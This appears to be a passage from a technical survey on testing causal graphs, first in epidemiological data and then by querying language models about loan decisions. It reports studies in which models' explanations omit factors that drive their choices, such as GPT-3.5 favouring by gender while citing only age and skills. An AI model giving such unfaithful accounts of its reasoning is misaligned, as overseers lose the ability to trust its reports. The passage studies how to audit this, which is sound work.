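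Suppose the agent switches at q = 5/7, and let p be the unknown probability P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)). Guessing 0 wins with probability qp, and guessing 1 wins with probability 1 − qp. At the switching point the two are equal, so qp = 1/2 and p = 0.7. Repeating the procedure with X set to 1, and with Y set to 0 in the other branch of the lottery, gives P(Y = 0 | do(X = 1)) = 0.1. Setting X changes the probabilities for Y, so the observer has learned from the agent's guesses alone that X is a cause of Y and how large the effect is.

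For larger graphs, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works backwards through their causes. A variable responds only to its parents when all the others are fixed, so interventions that fix the others reveal which variables are its parents. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and the recovered graphs and probabilities became less accurate as the allowed regret increased.

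The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any variable that influences the payoff.
- The observer knows how the payoff depends on the decision and the environment.
- No single way of deciding is best in every environment.
- The variables include all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The agent performs well under every mixture of "local interventions", which fix a variable or transform its value without reference to other variables.

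Even then, the result holds for "almost all" environments, not all, because in finely balanced cases a variable can affect the payoff without changing its expected value. The assumption about performance is the most demanding. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but not the full graph.

The recovered graph describes the agent's environment, not how the agent makes decisions, and the theorem does not imply that the agent could describe this graph in words. For the loan model, the graph would concern arrows such as Postcode → Income, which are about the applicants. It could therefore be used to check what the model reports about the world, separately from any check on its commitments about decisions.

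Lending also violates the assumption that decisions do not affect the payoff through the environment, because approving a loan leads to repayments, which determine the bank's profit. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this assumption and extends the result to settings with several agents.

An agent can also reveal a model by pursuing many goals in one unchanging environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that if an agent is good at goals with many steps, its choices determine approximately how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The more steps the agent can handle, the more accurate the recovered probabilities. Choices aimed only at the next state, even optimal ones, reveal nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20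 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with low average error, although the agent failed completely at some goals.

Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. If X and Y are two parts of the same state, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, because the probabilities of moving between states are usually compatible with either direction. The agent needs to know the direction only if someone might interfere with X or Y.

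*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and allows agents that choose randomly between actions, as language models often do when they generate answers. If an agent's average regret is low, its choices must still encode approximately what each action would lead to. When the agent sees only part of its environment, an observer can no longer recover the underlying probabilities in general, but the agent must still remember enough to distinguish situations with different consequences.

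Even perfect recovery would not answer every causal question. Nayebi proves that knowing the effects of interventions does not generally determine counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case given what did happen. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a $10,000 prize for predicting a coin toss. The choice of guess does not affect the expected winnings, but someone who guessed heads and lost would have won $10,000 by guessing tails.

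## How do epidemiologists test a causal graph on data?

Epidemiologists can rarely change a variable on purpose. They can't make people smoke for thirty years, for example, so they usually test causal graphs on records of what people did anyway. Researchers can refute a graph with such records, but they still have to decide how large a mismatch between the data and what the graph implies must be to matter, and what to do with a graph that fails.

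### From a drawing to a list of tests

Many researchers use dagitty, a free R package based on the DAGitty program. *Robust causal inference using directed acyclic graphs* (Textor, van der Zander and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates it with an example from sports medicine, in which researchers want to know whether warm-up exercises affect the risk of injury. They start by drawing a graph of ten variables, including the coach, the players' fitness, the team's motivation and previous injuries. They draw the graph before collecting data because it shows which variables to measure, and because nobody can fairly test a graph on the data that inspired it.

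The software lists the 64 independencies that the graph implies and tests each one. Even if the graph were right, about three of 64 tests would give p-values below 0.05 by chance, so the team corrects for the number of tests. Three violations remain, all between team motivation and warm-up exercises. According to the graph, these two variables should be independent given the coach, given the players' fitness, and given their sense of body position before the game.

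For the demonstration, the graph omits a necessary arrow from team motivation to warm-up exercises, so every test of this pair will fail given enough data. Textor and colleagues advise adding the arrow unless there is a compelling theoretical reason to leave it out.

The missing arrow affects the team's main result. To estimate the effect of warm-ups on injuries, the team must adjust for other variables, which means comparing players who are alike on those variables. Adjusting for fitness is enough under the original graph, but under the corrected graph the estimate will be biased unless the team also adjusts for motivation. Adjusting for both is valid under either graph.

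If all 64 tests had passed, the graph would have become more credible, but five other graphs imply the same independencies. Sometimes the same adjustment is valid under every equivalent graph. Textor and colleagues also examined a graph with 41 arrows from a study of hypertension and bilirubin, a pigment in the blood. It is one of 40 equivalent graphs, which disagree about the direction of 11 arrows. All 40 allow the same adjustment for estimating the effect of bilirubin on hypertension, but they share a valid adjustment for only 51 of the 136 possible pairs of cause and outcome.

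### Choosing a test

For continuous variables, the simplest test uses residuals, which are the parts of a variable that a regression does not predict. To test whether debt ratio and credit score are independent given income, an analyst predicts each from income. If the predicted debt ratio for an applicant is 30% and the actual ratio is 35%, the residual is 5 percentage points. The analyst then checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. With linear regressions, this correlation is the partial correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1 and should be close to zero if the graph is right.

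When relations are curved, linear regression can suggest a dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose the very young and the very old see doctors most often and also have the most complications from flu, but doctor visits and complications are unrelated among people of the same age. A straight line through either U-shaped pattern is almost flat, so both residuals are high at both ends of the age range and correlate with each other. Dagitty therefore also offers local polynomial regression, which can follow a curve.

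The chi-square test is the usual choice for categories. In the loan example with 70 approvals among high-income southerners instead of 80, the model approved 390 of 500 high-income applicants, or 78%. If postcode made no difference, we would expect 312 approvals in the North and 78 in the South, but there were 320 and 70. The test squares each gap between actual and expected counts, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results for approvals and rejections in both regions. The total is 4.66, which corresponds to the p-value of 0.03 given earlier.

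A test of Postcode ⊥ Decision | Income must also include the low-income applicants. Their counts fit the graph exactly, so the total stays at 4.66. But with two groups, chance alone produces a total that high about 10% of the time, so the violation is no longer significant.

This problem can become severe when there are many groups. *A Simple Unified Approach to Testing High-Dimensional Conditional Independences* (2022) gives an example from US census data, which include 41 countries of origin, 16 levels of education and 14 occupations. Holding all three fixed would split people into as many as 9,184 groups, most of them tiny or empty. Most pairs of variables in these data are clearly related, yet algorithms that build graphs from group-by-group tests typically find very few arrows.

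When the data mix categories and continuous variables, dagitty converts the categories into yes-or-no variables, computes residuals for everything, and looks for correlations between weighted combinations of the two sets of residuals. Users can also tell it to skip tests that hold many variables fixed. R Documentation's *Test Graph against Data* describes such tests as potentially "very unreliable".

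### How large is the violation?

In a large enough sample, almost any graph will fail a test based on p-values alone. In *Bidirectional Associations Between Blood Glucose and Blood Pressure*, Naskinova, Kolev and colleagues (2026) studied 55,386 adults from NHANES, a US national health survey, to find out whether high blood sugar raises blood pressure, the reverse, or both. They drew a graph from earlier research and tested 51 of the independencies it implied. In 46 of them, the variables were still dependent.

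With 25,000 people, a partial correlation of about 0.012 is enough for a p-value below 0.05. The researchers therefore treated a partial correlation as practically significant only if its size was above 0.05. They give partial correlations for 26 of the 46 failures, and 13 of these are below that limit. For example, body mass index and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, had a partial correlation of 0.02, so one explains 0.04% of the remaining variation in the other. Three of the 46 failures don't meet the corrected significance threshold that the researchers set, so by their own rule the count should be 43.

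Sample size cannot explain the largest violations. Fasting glucose and HbA1c had a partial correlation of 0.80, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure had one of 0.38. Each pair measures nearly the same thing, so a graph that implied they were independent given a few other variables was bound to fail.

In response, Naskinova and colleagues tried a model with three unmeasured factors, for metabolic syndrome, blood sugar and blood pressure, each of which causes two or three of the measurements. This is a sensible way to treat two measures of blood sugar, but the new model also fitted poorly. Its RMSEA, a standard index of misfit, was 0.149, and the researchers wanted a value below 0.08.

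They still concluded that blood pressure and glucose affect each other, and that the effect of blood pressure on glucose is stronger. Part of their evidence came from comparing matched groups of people with and without hypertension, but they used the original graph to choose the variables for matching. They call that graph "a useful approximation", but it had at least 13 violations above their own limit, so they would have needed to show that the missing arrows do not change the estimates.

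Confidence intervals make violations easier to judge than p-values do. A test based on p-values would find no violation whether the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.02 or from −0.3 to 0.4. But the first interval is good evidence that any dependence is small, while the second mainly shows that the study had too little data.

Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time*, analysed 33,374 operations at an American hospital to find out whether surgery goes faster when the surgeon and nurses have often worked together. For each independence that their causal graph implied, they regressed one of the two variables on the other and on the variables to be held fixed, then plotted the estimate with its 95% interval. The estimates were not exactly zero, but the researchers judged them negligible and kept the graph.

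Whether a violation is negligible depends on the size of the effect under study, and here that effect was also small. Operations were 0.019 to 0.037 standard deviations shorter, or about two to four minutes, when the surgeon and scrub nurse were one standard deviation more familiar with each other. A leftover dependence of 0.03 would count as negligible under general guides to correlation, but it would be as large as the reported effect.

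Some researchers decide in advance how large a violation must be to count. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* treated an independence as refuted only if the whole 95% interval lay above 0.05 or below −0.05. Dagitty has a similar option that tests whether a dependence is larger than a tolerance the user chooses.

*Too threatened to try*, an ecology paper about research on rays and skates, used a far more lenient rule. A test failed only if its p-value was below 0.05 and its R², the share of variation explained, was above 0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. All 35 implied independencies passed. Of the 30 NHANES tests with a reported partial correlation, only three would fail under this rule, compared with 13 under the researchers' 0.05 limit and 26 by their p-values. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, because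 the choice can change the verdict this much.

### What a failed test can mean

Even a large violation does not show which part of a graph is wrong. *Refining the Allostatic Self-Efficacy Theory of Fatigue and Depression Using Causal Inference* (Hess, von Werder and colleagues, 2024) tests the theory that fatigue arises when the brain concludes that it is losing control over the body. According to the theory, people may become depressed if they also doubt their general ability to cope (low self-efficacy).

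The researchers turned this into a graph with the arrows Bodily control → Fatigue, Fatigue → Depression and Self-efficacy → Depression, plus arrows from age and gender to all four variables. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. The data were questionnaires from 60 healthy volunteers. With five independencies to test, they set the threshold for each at 0.01. They later added two other tests to see whether the results depended on the method. The table gives the p-values. Every test also holds age and gender fixed.

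| Implied independence | Preregistered test | Covariance test | Kernel test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily control ⊥ Self-efficacy | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.000005 |
| Bodily control ⊥ Depression, given Fatigue | 0.000006 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |
| Bodily control ⊥ Depression, given Fatigue and Self-efficacy | 0.0002 | 0.0101 | 0.023 |
| Fatigue ⊥ Self-efficacy | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.0013 |
| Fatigue ⊥ Self-efficacy, given Bodily control | 0.13 | 0.037 | 0.12 |

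The preregistered test rejected four of the five. Hess and colleagues point out that one missing arrow, from Bodily control to Self-efficacy, could explain most of these rejections. It would directly explain the first row. It would also make bodily control a common cause of fatigue and self-efficacy, so these two would be related unless bodily control was held fixed, as in the last two rows. Bodily control would also have a second route to depression, through self-efficacy, which would explain the second row. A test of one pair of variables can therefore fail because an arrow is missing between a different pair.

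The third row is harder to explain. If the new arrow were the only one missing, bodily control and depression should be independent given both fatigue and self-efficacy. The preregistered test rejected this independence, while the covariance test narrowly missed the threshold for rejecting it. Hess and colleagues call the evidence mixed and do not add an arrow from Bodily control to Depression. But the revised graph also fails the preregistered test.

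The first, second and fourth rows could also have explanations other than a missing arrow. They would look the same if self-efficacy affected bodily control instead, or if a hidden common cause, such as a long illness, affected both. Hess and colleagues chose the arrow's direction on theoretical grounds, because a general belief in one's abilities plausibly includes beliefs about one's body.

Measurement error can make a correct graph fail a test. Suppose that in the chain Smoking → Tar → Lung damage, smoking and tar have a correlation of 0.6, as do tar and lung damage. If researchers measured tar perfectly, the partial correlation between smoking and lung damage given tar would be zero. If their measurements had a correlation of 0.8 with the true amount of tar, the partial correlation would be about 0.17, because people with the same measured tar would still differ in their actual tar. The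 same could have happened with fatigue, since two people with equal scores on a questionnaire may not be equally tired. Bodily control was even harder to measure. No questionnaire for it existed, so the researchers added up two scales from a questionnaire on body awareness.

Selection into a study can also create dependence, as it did among the rejected loan applicants. Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024), in *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, give the example of a study of exercise and memory that recruits from care homes. Residents who exercise a lot are more likely to be there because of a poor memory, so exercise and memory could be negatively related among residents even if they were unrelated among older people in general.

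The NHANES study may contain a case of this. Its graph implied that age and sex were independent, but the test rejected this (p = 0.0002). Age does not affect sex, so adding an arrow between them would be an odd way to fix the graph. A more likely explanation is that the study excluded pregnant women, who are mostly young, and that women tend to live longer than men.

Finally, the test may assume the wrong shape for a relation, as in the example of age and flu. This is less likely to explain most of the failures in the fatigue study, because the kernel test, which does not assume straight lines, also rejected three of the independencies. The study's one clear pass is weaker evidence, because with 60 people and a threshold of 0.01, a standard correlation test would miss a true partial correlation of 0.33 about half the time.

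### Negative controls

Tests of independence usually can't show whether the cause and outcome of main interest share a hidden cause, because the graph already has an arrow between them. Epidemiologists look for hidden causes using negative controls, which are variables chosen because a particular effect should be absent.

Suppose older people who get a flu vaccine are less likely to die during the winter. The vaccine may protect them, or people in better health may be more likely to get vaccinated. Researchers can look at deaths in the autumn, after vaccination but before flu begins to spread, when the vaccine cannot yet prevent flu deaths. Vaccination and autumn deaths should be independent if the study has adjusted for all relevant differences in health. If vaccinated people still die less often in the autumn after adjustment, the study has missed some of those differences, and the winter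 comparison probably exaggerates the vaccine's benefit.

Here autumn death is a negative control outcome. Researchers can also use a negative control exposure, a supposed cause that should have no effect. To test whether smoking during pregnancy reduces birth weight, for example, they could compare the mother's smoking with the father's. Both reflect the family's circumstances, but the father's smoking should affect the baby much less. If both were equally strongly associated with birth weight, family circumstances would be a more likely explanation than the mother's smoking.

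The surgical study could have used a negative control. Its graph assumes that the nurse manager does not consider the patient's condition when assigning nurses. None of the independence tests could check this directly, because the data do not include the patient's condition. Blood tests from before the operation would be a suitable control outcome, because the surgeon's history with a nurse cannot affect them. If familiar teams had patients with worse results, the assumption would be wrong.

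A negative control is useful only if researchers understand what affects it. If the vaccine reduced autumn deaths in some unexpected way, researchers would mistake that effect for bias. Finding no association between the vaccine and the control is evidence only against bias from hidden causes that affect the control. Deaths from lightning, for example, would probably be unrelated to vaccination even if a study had adjusted badly for health.

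### How often do researchers test their graphs?

For a long time, applied health researchers almost never tested their graphs against data. None of the 234 articles from 1999 to 2017 that Tennant and colleagues reviewed reported doing so. The graphs typically had many missing arrows to test. One with the median 12 variables and the median 29 arrows would have no arrow between 37 pairs of variables. However, more than a third of the published graphs included unobserved variables, which make some of the tests impossible. Some researchers may also have lacked convenient software, since Textor and colleagues described the R package in print only at the end of this period.

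*A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) still describes such tests as rare. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four prestigious medical journals. They did not record whether researchers had tested the graphs, but they found that for 70% of the graphs, the article did not specify any evidence for the arrows. In 54% of cases, the researchers adjusted for different variables from those their graph implied, so testing the graph would have had little value for their analysis.

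### Does revising a graph make the test worthless?

Any graph will pass its tests if researchers add enough arrows. If they add one after each failed test, some of the new arrows will reflect noise, and the final graph will fit the data even if it is wrong. For this reason, Textor and colleagues warn against revising a graph based purely on data. Researchers also can't test a revised graph on the same dataset they used to revise it.

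Never revising a graph would be worse, because researchers would have to keep using graphs they knew were wrong. One safeguard is to require more than a low p-value before changing a graph. In *Environmental Noise Exposure and Sleep Habits among Children*, four of 165 tests had p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. Chance alone would produce about eight p-values below 0.05 in 165 tests, and the correlations were weak, so the researchers did not change their graphs. In *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*, researchers added 13 arrows to a graph based on earlier literature. They looked for large violations as well as low p-values, and used their medical knowledge to choose the arrows. This makes the arrows less likely to reflect noise, but the same data still cannot provide an independent test of the revised graph.

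Preregistration lets readers tell which graph came first. The study of COVID-19 and trial design was a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before the results were known. The researchers later decided their original graph was probably wrong and added connections until it no longer conflicted with the data. They used the new graph only in exploratory analyses, so readers can see what the original plan would have shown. Hess and colleagues likewise present their revised graph as a hypothesis for future studies.

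With enough data, researchers can revise the graph on one half and test it on the other instead of waiting for a future study. An independence that failed in the first half only by chance has a 5% chance of failing again in the second, at a threshold of 0.05. The surgical study had more than enough data for this, but the fatigue study would have had only 30 people in each half.

Fresh data can also test for unnecessary arrows, which independence tests miss. *Validating Causal Diagrams of Human Health Risks for Spaceflight* used rodent bone data to check that variables were correlated where the graph suggested they would be, and independent where the graph implied they would be. The correlation check relies on the no-cancellation assumption.

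Splitting a dataset leaves in place any flaws that both halves share. If a poor measure of tar makes smoking and lung damage look directly connected in one half, it will do the same in the other, and the researchers will confirm an arrow that doesn't exist. Data from another source that measured and recruited people differently would be a better test, but they may lack the necessary variables. Naskinova and colleagues tried to check their model of blood sugar and blood pressure on 4,240 people from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. The data had no HbA1c or waist measurements, so the researchers could not estimate the effects between blood sugar and blood pressure that they most wanted to confirm.

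## Which claims in a model's reported graph can be checked by querying it?

An auditor of a language model can write loan applications, submit them and read the decisions, instead of relying on records that somebody else collected. If an application gives a debt ratio of 30%, the model receives exactly 30%, so there is none of the measurement error that complicates studies of smoking or fatigue. But the auditor can set only what appears in the prompt, and a model might report arrows between variables that never appear there.

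### What the auditor controls

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, treats the prompt as the cause and the output as the effect. The output is random, with probabilities that depend on the prompt. The prompt is a root variable, meaning that nothing in the graph causes it. P(output | prompt) therefore equals P(output | do(prompt)), and the auditor need not worry about hidden common causes of the prompt and the output.

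The auditor can therefore access the variables of the reported graph only as parts of the prompt. To carry out do(Income = high), they write a high income on the application and leave the rest unchanged. They then run the model many times on each version of the application and compare the approval rates.

Questions about individual cases are harder. Suppose the model approves a certain application 50% of the time with a southern postcode and 60% with a northern one, and it has just rejected the application with the southern postcode. How likely is it that the model would have approved it with the northern one? Beckers argues that the auditor can run the model again with the northern postcode, which gives 60%. An earlier method reuses the random draws from the original run. For a one-word decision this gives 20%, because 10 of every 50 rejections would have been approvals with the northern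 postcode. The earlier method also needs access to the sampling process, which the most popular commercial models don't offer. Both methods give the same overall approval rates, which are all an auditor needs to test a reported graph.

### Claims about applicants and claims about decisions

Three of the loan graph's independencies, such as Postcode ⊥ Debt ratio | Income, involve only the applicant's details. When the auditor writes all of these details, the independencies describe the auditor's sample. If the auditor happened to give southerners higher debt ratios than northerners on the same income, Postcode ⊥ Debt ratio | Income would fail regardless of the model's output. Postcode ⊥ Decision | Income also depends partly on the sample, as it did with the bank's applicants.

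The claim that the model's answers could contradict is Decision ⊥ {Postcode, Income} | Debt ratio, Credit history. If each of the four details has two possible values, the auditor can write 16 different applications. Grouping them by debt ratio and credit history gives four groups of four, and the graph implies that all applications within a group have the same chance of approval. The auditor therefore has 12 equalities to check, one for each free number that this claim removed from the joint distribution earlier. The auditor can also invent applicants who might not appear in the bank's records, such as someone with a high income and a high debt ratio.

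To test whether the decision ignores Later repayment, the auditor adds a sentence about repayments. The sentence must make clear that it concerns the loan under review. Otherwise the model might treat it as credit history from an older loan, which the graph allows to affect the decision. The companion paper *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?* bases its audit on these two kinds of check: irrelevant edits and information from after the outcome.

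### When the application leaves something out

Omitting one of the decision's reported parents changes what the test measures. Suppose an application gives a postcode and a low debt ratio but no income or credit history. With the numbers from the earlier loan example, the chance that the applicant has a good credit history is 76% in the North and 59% in the South, because more northerners have high incomes, and people with high incomes are more likely to have good credit histories.

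A model that bases its decisions on credit history could therefore treat the two applicants differently and still be consistent with its graph. If the application also gave the applicant's income, the graph would imply that postcode no longer mattered, even without the credit history. A regulator might object to any use of postcode as a substitute for credit history, but to test whether postcode has a direct effect, the auditor should include both reported parents in every application.

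The direct effect of income on the decision is the change in the approval rate when income changes and every other detail stays the same. The total effect also includes the effect of the changes in debt ratio and credit history that a change in income would cause for a real person. In the example, moving from a low to a high income has a total effect of 50 percentage points (approval rises from 30% to 80%) and a direct effect of zero. An auditor who also gave richer applicants smaller debts could find a 50-point difference and wrongly conclude that the model had left out an arrow from Income to Decision.

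### A query for each kind of claim

The table lists the main claims a reported graph can contain, with an example of each. The approval rates come from decision queries, in which the model decides a case. In a belief query, the model estimates how likely one detail is, given others.

| Claim | Loan example | Query | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent arrow | Postcode has no direct effect on Decision | Change the postcode and keep every other detail | The approval rate changes |
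| Present arrow | Debt ratio has a direct effect on Decision | Change the debt ratio in many different applications | The approval rate never changes |
| Direction of effect | A higher debt ratio makes approval less likely | Raise the debt ratio in steps | The approval rate rises |
| Complete mediator | Income acts only through debt ratio and credit history | Change income with both mediators on the form, and again with both missing | Income still matters with both on the form |
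| Stability across contexts | The model uses the same rule at every branch | Submit the same applications from another branch | Approval rates differ for the same debt ratio and credit history |
| Inadmissible later information | Decision does not depend on Later repayment | Add a sentence about repayments on this loan | The approval rate changes |
| Independence between details | Postcode says nothing more about debt ratio once income is known | Ask how likely a high debt ratio is, for each postcode at the same income | The answers differ |
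| Arrow between unstated inner concepts | Perceived risk affects perceived honesty | None | Not observable |

An arrow in the reported graph is easier to test with queries than with records. In records, opposite effects in different applications can cancel out, but with queries an auditor can examine one application at a time. If a higher debt ratio makes no difference in any application the auditor tries, the arrow from debt ratio is doubtful, though the ratio could still matter in an application they didn't try.

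The graph's arrows don't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so the auditor has to ask the model that separately. The mediator test needs two versions of the application, one that includes debt ratio and credit history and one that omits them. If income makes no difference even when they are omitted, there is no effect for them to mediate.

Querying the model cannot check arrows that involve concepts existing only inside it. Suppose the model had reported Debt ratio → Perceived risk → Decision. The application has no line for perceived risk, so the auditor cannot edit it directly. This chain also implies the same response to every edit of the existing lines as a direct arrow from Debt ratio to Decision. The auditor could add "risk: high" to the form, but this would give the model somebody else's rating instead of changing its own.

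The graphs of Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues place concepts between the text and the prediction. The researchers get values for those concepts by asking the model to label each text, then infer the arrows between concepts from how the labels vary together. The model might not use anything like those labels when it makes its prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that its labels and reasoning may be unfaithful.

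### What belief queries add

An auditor can use belief queries to test independencies among the applicant's details. The auditor leaves one detail out and asks about it: "An applicant lives in the South and has a high income. How likely is a high debt ratio?" Asking the same question about an applicant in the North tests whether Postcode ⊥ Debt ratio | Income holds in the model's beliefs.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, used belief queries to test more than 20 language models on a collider with two independent causes. The prompts described the causes and how they worked, then asked for a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers measured two things:

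- How much the judged probability of one cause depends on the other when the effect is unknown. It should not depend on it at all.
- How much the judged probability of one cause falls when the effect is present and the other cause turns out to be present too. This fall is called explaining away.

Most of the models treated the causes as independent, whereas the 48 students in the comparison group tended to treat them as related. The models also showed stronger explaining away than the students, whose estimates fell by only about 10 percentage points. Adding irrelevant sentences to the prompts made the models violate independence more often, though still less often than the students did.

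An auditor could ask similar questions about the loan graph's collider, Debt ratio → Decision ← Credit history. If the model's beliefs follow the graph, it should treat debt ratio and credit history as unrelated among applicants with the same income, but as related among those it rejects. The earlier example of 400 applicants showed this pattern.

Dettki and colleagues' results show that most models can reason correctly from a causal graph described in the prompt. An auditor wants to know whether a model's beliefs match its own graph when the prompt doesn't mention that graph. General knowledge may then have more influence. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), an earlier study of four models, notes that knowledge of a subject can lead a model to infer a connection between causes that should be independent. Dettki and colleagues reduced this influence in some prompts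 by replacing the variables' names with random strings. An auditor can't do this, because they want to test what the model believes about real postcodes and debts.

Belief queries can also cover interventions. For example, we can ask the model how many of 1,000 randomly chosen people would have high incomes if a government moved them to the North. The answer can show whether the model believes that postcode affects income or the reverse.

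*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models stated in different conversations often broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one. Stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. But a model that can see its previous answer may repeat it, which would make a test of independence too easy to pass. Asking in separate conversations is safer, provided the auditor repeats each question often enough to average out the variation in answers.

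### Do beliefs account for decisions?

A model could violate one of the independencies among the applicant's details and still decide exactly as it reported. If it predicted more debt for southerners than for northerners on the same income, that would contradict the missing arrow from Postcode to Debt ratio, but it need not affect decisions where the application states the debt ratio. Such predictions matter mainly when an application omits a detail and the model has to infer it.

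Some reports might include a belief as a step towards the decision, such as the applicant's chance of repaying the loan. The auditor can't set this belief but can ask for it and check whether it accounts for the decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. In separate conversations, they asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition and which action it would choose for the same patient. If the stated probability contains all the model's information about the patient's condition, the action should not help predict the true diagnosis once that probability is known.

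The actions helped, so the models had relevant information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. A model that stated probabilities and chose actions at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also checked that the choices shifted systematically with the stated probabilities. A bank would struggle to use the method, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

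Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 judgements and decisions about each case and tested whether a single underlying degree of belief could predict them. The cases came from kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many answers. For weak models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

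Even so, the belief a model states in one conversation may not be the belief behind its decision in another, because its reasoning may differ between the two. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and state a probability each time. About half the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences in the preceding reasoning.

### Changing one factor and nothing else

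The simplest way to edit an application is to use a template in which the auditor replaces "North" with "South", so anyone can check that the two versions differ in only one word. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age and skills but never gender.

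Some details can't be changed separately, such as income, debt payments and the debt ratio when an application lists all three. With an income of £40,000 and payments of £12,000, the ratio is 30%. Raising the income to £80,000 without changing the payments would lower the ratio to 15%. To keep it at 30%, the auditor would have to raise the payments to £24,000, and the model might react to the larger payments. If the auditor changed only the income figure, the three figures would be inconsistent. The auditor could avoid the problem by listing the ratio without the payments, which also matches the variables in the reported graph.

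Templates also cover only part of what a model may read in practice. In an applicant's letter, the postcode might be obvious from the name of a school or a remark about the local football club. Another language model can rewrite the letter to change all such clues together and keep it natural, but it may also change the tone, the length or an important fact.

Matton and colleagues used a second language model to make edits of this sort in their main experiments. Some edits replaced a concept's value and others removed the information. Their method assumes that each concept can change without affecting the others, which is not true of income, payments and debt ratio. Removing a detail is also not equivalent to replacing it, because the model may infer the missing value from the rest.

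Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues accept a rewritten text only if the concept they wanted to change moved in the intended direction and no more than one or two other concepts changed. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, up to five times. If every attempt fails, the researchers leave that edit out.

This tolerance suits their purpose of collecting texts with many different combinations of concepts. An auditor should be stricter and reject any rewrite that changes a reported parent of the decision. If a rewrite that changed the postcode also weakened the credit history, a fall in the approval rate would be no evidence that the model used postcode.

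The checks can also miss changes to anything outside the list of concepts. In one of the researchers' examples, a patient has a strong headache that gets worse in the light. The rewrite removes the sensitivity to light, as intended, but also adds that the headache began that morning. If the list has no concept for when symptoms began, the rewrite can pass. The same model also writes and judges the edit, so it may miss its own mistakes. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues suggest human audits or agreement between several models as further safeguards.

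### Counterfactual texts from a known graph

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid editing finished texts. LIBERTy is a benchmark for methods that explain language models, and it contains nurse interviews, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements for job applications. For each type of text, the researchers wrote down a causal graph with an equation for every concept. They sampled values for the concepts and had GPT-4o turn them into a text, using a template and some background about the author. To create a counterfactual version, they followed three steps:

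1. Keep the noise terms, the template and the background from the original text.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a text from the new values.

In one pair, the nurse's gender changes from male to female and the department changes from psychiatry to intensive care. The equation for department rounds 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise to a whole number. Gender is coded 1 for men and 0 for women, and this nurse's race is coded 0. If the noise was 0.8, the total is 1.7 for the man, which rounds to 2 (psychiatry), and 1.2 for the woman, which rounds to 1 (intensive care). The noise is the same in both versions, so only the change of gender causes the change of department.

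GPT-4o always chose its most likely next word when it wrote the texts. With random choices, the second version could have told a completely different story, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of the concept from that of the new story. Small differences still remain, such as the man's interview greeting him as James at the start while the woman's opens without a name.

These pairs measure total effects. In the personal statements, gender affects the applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, which change when gender does. When GPT-4o judged the applicants, changing gender shifted its probabilities for the possible ratings by a total of 0.21 on average. GPT-4o might have responded only to the changes in education and experience, so this shift doesn't show that it used gender. To test for a direct effect, an auditor would need pairs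 that keep those concepts fixed.

Toker and colleagues also compared four ways of prompting a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to rewrite the personal statements. One prompt asked only for the change, and another, called "Fix All", also told Gemini to keep every other concept the same. A third told it to keep the causes of the edited concept the same but let its effects change. They describe the third prompt as the best, but in their own results Fix All ranked the effects of different changes correctly 58% of the time, compared with 54% for the third prompt and 49% for the simplest. This is surprising, because the benchmark measures total effects and Fix All aims at direct ones. Gemini may have predicted changes in education and experience so poorly that keeping them the same gave better results.

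Across all three datasets, rewriting a text did worse than searching for an existing one with the desired value and similar content. The best search method ranked effects correctly 74% of the time, compared with 49% for rewriting. Toker and colleagues explain that a language model edits as a human editor would, without knowing the process that generated the texts. This is strong evidence against using rewrites to estimate total effects, but weaker evidence against using them to test for an absent arrow, because the auditor then wants the other concepts to stay the same.

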